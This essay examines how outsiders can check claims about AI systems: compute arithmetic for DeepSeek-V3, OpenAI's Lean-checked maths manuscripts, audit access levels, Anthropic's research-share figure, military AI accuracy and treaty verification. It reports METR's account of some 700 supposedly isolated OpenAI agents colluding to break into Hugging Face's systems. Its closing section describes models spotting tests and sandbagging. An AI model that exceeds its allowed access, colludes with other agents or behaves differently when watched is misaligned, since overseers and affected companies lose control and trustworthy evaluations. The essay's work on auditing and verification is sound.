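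In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published enough figures for outsiders to check its account of a training run. The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a short piece of text. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two to run the model and four to work out the adjustments:

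6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek said this took 2.66 million GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one chip working for one hour. The average speed of each chip was therefore:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.66 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 340 trillion operations per second

DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chip, which can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in 8-bit arithmetic. Much of the work was done in 8-bit, which is less precise. The calculated speed is 17 per cent of the 8-bit limit and 35 per cent of the 16-bit limit, which is plausible for a well-run cluster.

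This check could have exposed any claim below about 460,000 GPU-hours, which the run would have needed even at the chip's maximum 8-bit speed. An analyst who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would also notice the error, because the resulting speed would be more than three times the chip's maximum.

The result supports the stated GPU-hours but does not confirm them. Any speed between 20 and 50 per cent of the 16-bit limit would be believable, and that range corresponds to between 1.8 and 4.6 million GPU-hours. Most of the inputs also came from DeepSeek. Outsiders can download the model and count its parameters, but they cannot count the training tokens. If DeepSeek had understated the tokens and the hours by the same proportion, the calculated speed would not have changed.

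DeepSeek estimated a training cost of $5.6 million by multiplying 2.79 million GPU-hours, which include the later stages of training, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many news reports presented this as the total cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

### Data centres seen from above

Many developers publish neither the size of a model nor the length of its training. Outsiders can instead use the size of a company's data centres to estimate how much computing it could do. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate how much electricity each site can draw. Its September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, put xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts.

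To estimate the number of chips from a power figure, an analyst has to assume how much power each chip needs, including its share of cooling and networking. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 946 megawatts would supply about 470,000 chips, compared with about 630,000 at 1.5 kilowatts.

An estimate of how many chips a site could power can refute a company's claim to have more, but it cannot show what the company does with them. At the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved, 470,000 chips could complete its 2.66 million GPU-hours of work in less than six hours. Images from a satellite that passes once a day would show no change in the building.

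### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Outsiders can sometimes check a result without access to the model that produced it. A mathematical proof is the best case, because its validity does not depend on who wrote it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

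OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The 17 withdrawn or revised papers make up 2.4 per cent of those released.

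Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found them in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the three withdrawals. Fewer errors probably remain if OpenAI found these by auditing every paper than if outsiders came across them in their first day of reading.

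More intensive checking has found more mistakes. The developers of OSVerify, an AI tool that looks for errors in proofs, ran it on 11 OpenAI preprints on major problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the tool found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint, that OpenAI's own review had missed them all, and that experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived revision. The developers stand to benefit from this result, and 11 papers on famous problems are not a random sample. Still, 2.4 per cent is clearly a minimum for the share of papers with mistakes, though not for the share with false conclusions.

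A clean report from an AI reviewer is also weak evidence. In another case in the same notes, twelve rounds of checks by leading models found nothing wrong with an early draft of a proof, but OSVerify then found an error that affected three places. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which describes OSVerify, treats experts' time as the scarce resource. By the paper's own measurements, the tool cut the number of invalid candidates that people had to review by 46 per cent on average compared with other methods.

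#### What a Lean check establishes

Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so readers need not trust the model that wrote it. But as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. If the two differ, the proof could be valid but prove something else. Checking this is the same task as working out what a stated figure means.

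The formal proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it is never negative when x is −1 or more. They gave a chatbot a "proof" of this that used the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The chatbot used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

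Bastounis and his co-authors then compared OpenAI's written solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with its Lean version. One estimate in the written solution limits the size of a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The nearest Lean version needs five more, so it proves a weaker result, and by a different argument. Another estimate differs in both formula and argument between the two versions.

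Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not say that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the code does not guarantee the paper's intermediate steps, which other mathematicians may want to reuse. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI answered that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That would explain why the code and the written proof differ, but readers would still have to check the written proof separately.

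The three researchers also argue that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because the problem is harder than some problems already known to be unsolvable by computer. A mathematician can still compare one paper with its code line by line.

Few people have done this for the rest of the release. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems were prominent. AI did the survey's first reading and labelled the headline result as formalised in 19 of the 38 families, and only companion results as formalised in five others. Xie did not compile any of the Lean code, and none of the manuscripts had been peer reviewed.

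#### Claims about how the model did it

The manuscripts are evidence about mathematics. OpenAI also made claims about its model, and published proofs support those much less well.

Outsiders cannot directly test the model's success rate. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems. Dividing the 372 families of results by 4,000 gives about 9 per cent, but this is not really a success rate because a family can contain several results, some may be wrong, and OpenAI published only those it judged significant, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well, which would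 let outsiders calculate a proper rate and see which kinds of problem the model fails to solve.

The denominator also affects the cost. OpenAI says the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If every failed attempt took as long as a successful one, the cost per family would be:

3 hours × 4,000 ÷ 372 ≈ 32 hours

The true figure could be higher or lower, because OpenAI may have spent more or less time on the failures. Information about failures was also missing in August, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per result, but the programmer Simon Willison noticed that it had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success (Willison (2026)).

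Another claim is that the model worked largely by itself. OpenAI says most results came from one fixed procedure, but it did not publish the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much guidance they contained. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Even a flawless Lean proof could not settle that dispute, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the ideas.

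Some claims of novelty have already failed when experts checked them. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president said GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found published solutions that he did not know about. OpenAI first said that the problems behind the ten results announced in August had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. These results may still be correct and useful, but they are weaker evidence of what the model can do without earlier work.

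On 26 October OpenAI announced another proof, 1,147 pages long, that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. It gave the proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Their caution is reasonable after the withdrawals, but the claim is unsupported until outside mathematicians can read the proof, regardless of OpenAI's record.

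OpenAI also consulted an advisory group of mathematicians. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* calls the group independent and says OpenAI formed it. The group has not endorsed the findings, so its involvement is not evidence that they are right.

### Access inside the company

An AI developer may say that a model cannot help someone build a biological weapon, or that staff followed the company's safety rules before a release. To check either claim, outsiders need access that only the company can grant.

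*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) that would show readers how much an audit can establish. The paper's cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | What auditors get | Length | What they could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Use of the model, limited documents | Weeks to a few months | Hidden models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
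| AAL-2 | Some of the model's internals, records, interviews | Months | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | All models, training data and decisions | Several years | Collusion, tampered monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks of hardware and sites | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

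At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. If they test a model for three weeks and find no sign that it can carry out new kinds of cyberattack, they have shown only that their tests did not reveal the ability. At AAL-2, they would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. These checks would catch a developer that published only its best results.

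In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest, if companies and governments invested in them. The group includes staff of the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, which could both gain work from such a system. But the group is frank about what each level would miss, which makes the proposal easier to judge.

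The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, without saying what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest a definition with three levels:

- **AL1**: evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers, and receive minimal information about it.
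- **AL2**: they also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and receive substantial information.
- **AL3**: they can examine everything inside the model, retrain it, and see comprehensive information about how the company built and tested it.

They match these levels to the code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The match is their own reading, and the EU has not adopted it.

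Evaluators need time as much as they need access. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but has little time to find out why a model failed one or to design a better one. Charnock and colleagues warn that limited access can leave dangerous abilities undetected. It can also lead evaluators to overstate an ability, because they cannot repeat a surprising result.

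Companies have good reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access. An evaluator who can retrain a model, or see how its safeguards work, could leak information that helps an attacker. Evaluators who work for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and his co-authors think companies can manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, supervised reading rooms and software that lets evaluators run an analysis without copying the model.

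METR's work shows how much even limited cooperation can reveal. In August 2026 it published a brief investigation of how OpenAI's AI agents, during a test of their hacking ability, had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, figures that nobody could have obtained from outside. Such cooperation can come with conditions. For example, METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval.

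### How much research AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

The success criterion is the verb "leads", and the rater applies it to each piece of work. A rater that was slightly too generous could inflate the total a good deal. If it wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people led, and missed a tenth of what Claude led, a true share of 20 per cent would appear as:

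0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26 per cent

But the February figure is evidence against an error of that kind. A rater that wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of people's work would have reported about 10 per cent in February even if Claude had led nothing. A critic who attributes the increase to generous ratings would have to show that the rater changed between February and August, or that the later work was harder to judge.

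The 26 per cent figure therefore has some support, but only from data that Anthropic holds. Outside reviewers could test it by rating a random sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings. About 300 items would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The reviewers would need to see confidential research, so an auditor with access to the company's records would be suitable.

Even a correct figure would not show that research had become 26 per cent faster. If the share measures working time, and everything else takes as long as before, research could speed up by at most:

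1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times

It would reach that limit only if the work Claude led took no time. But Claude might also speed up work that people lead, which the 26 per cent does not include.

### Accuracy claims for military AI

Armies seldom publish accuracy figures for their AI systems, and the figures that become public usually come from journalists' sources. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, who were Israeli intelligence officers, said the army had approved wide use of the system after staff checked a random sample of several hundred people and found 90 per cent of the identifications correct. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for comparing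 intelligence sources.

If the 90 per cent figure is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong to an armed group. The sample was large enough to limit sampling error. With a sample of 300, the 95 per cent interval would be about 86 to 93 per cent, or 2,600 to 5,100 people wrongly identified.

The way the staff judged success raises greater doubt. They reportedly checked whether a person was affiliated with an armed group, which is not the same as being a lawful target. They also worked for the organisation that wanted to use the system. If they relied on the same intelligence as the software, they could have repeated its mistakes. The figure also covers only people the system marked, so it does not show how many militants the system missed.

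A single average accuracy figure can hide how much a system's performance depends on conditions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition system, correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and that Maven's rate could fall to 30 per cent in snow.

To check either system, outsiders would need the cases the army tested and reliable information about the right answers. Wreckage or a better photograph might show whether an object was a tank, but there may be no evidence both sides would accept about whether a person belonged to an armed group.

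### Agreements between states

If two governments agreed to limit AI, each would want proof that the other was complying. AAL-4 is partly a response to this problem. Brundage and colleagues link it to arms control and think it might eventually be needed to verify American and Chinese cooperation on basic safety standards. Under AAL-4, auditors would make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reported hidden computing.

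In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to monitor large training runs. Special software on each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a detailed record of the run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to confirm that the recorded training produced those fingerprints. They would also need a list of who owned every advanced chip.

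Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a hidden training run used 1 per cent of the chips on the list, the chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of 300 would be:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

For a run that used only 0.1 per cent of the chips, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000. The method works only if nobody can forge the fingerprints. Inspectors also cannot select a chip that is missing from the list, just as measuring graphite from declared reactors would not reveal a secret one.

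A state could also comply with a limit on training and still make its AI more capable by giving an existing model more computing time for each task. The parties to an agreement would have to decide whether it covered this practice. Each government would fear that inspectors might steal its models or learn about its military work. An AI inspection could expose far more than the samples at issue in the talks with North Korea would have.

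### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Analysts calculated Trinity's yield from a count of fissions, but no equivalent measurement shows what an AI model can do. The number of training operations comes closest, but better data or a better training method can produce the same ability with less computing, and developers keep both secret. An analyst who knew the exact size of a training run could therefore still badly misjudge the model's abilities.

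AI systems also change faster than weapons. A missile's range stays much the same until engineers modify the missile, whereas a developer can update a model, its harness or its safeguards overnight. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Weapons can change quickly too, as when the Army changed Patriot's software during the 1991 war. But a 1991 test of Patriot is obviously out of date, whereas customers may well assume that last month's test of an AI model still applies.

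Physics sets upper limits for weapons. The 6 kg of plutonium in the Trinity device could not have released more than about 109 kt by fission. AI has no comparable limit. When a model fails a test, the evaluator learns only that it failed with those prompts, tools and amount of effort. Someone else may get a better result later, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Successes can also mislead if the model cheated or had seen the answers, so a score is a lower bound on ability only after the evaluator has ruled these out.

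Some AI models, unlike missiles, can tell from the wording or setting of a task that it is probably a test, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. A model might follow its safety rules more carefully, or perform below its ability on a dangerous task, which is called sandbagging. More realistic tests help, but the evaluator may not know whether the model still recognised them as tests. Auditors with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it did. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use, which only the developer has.
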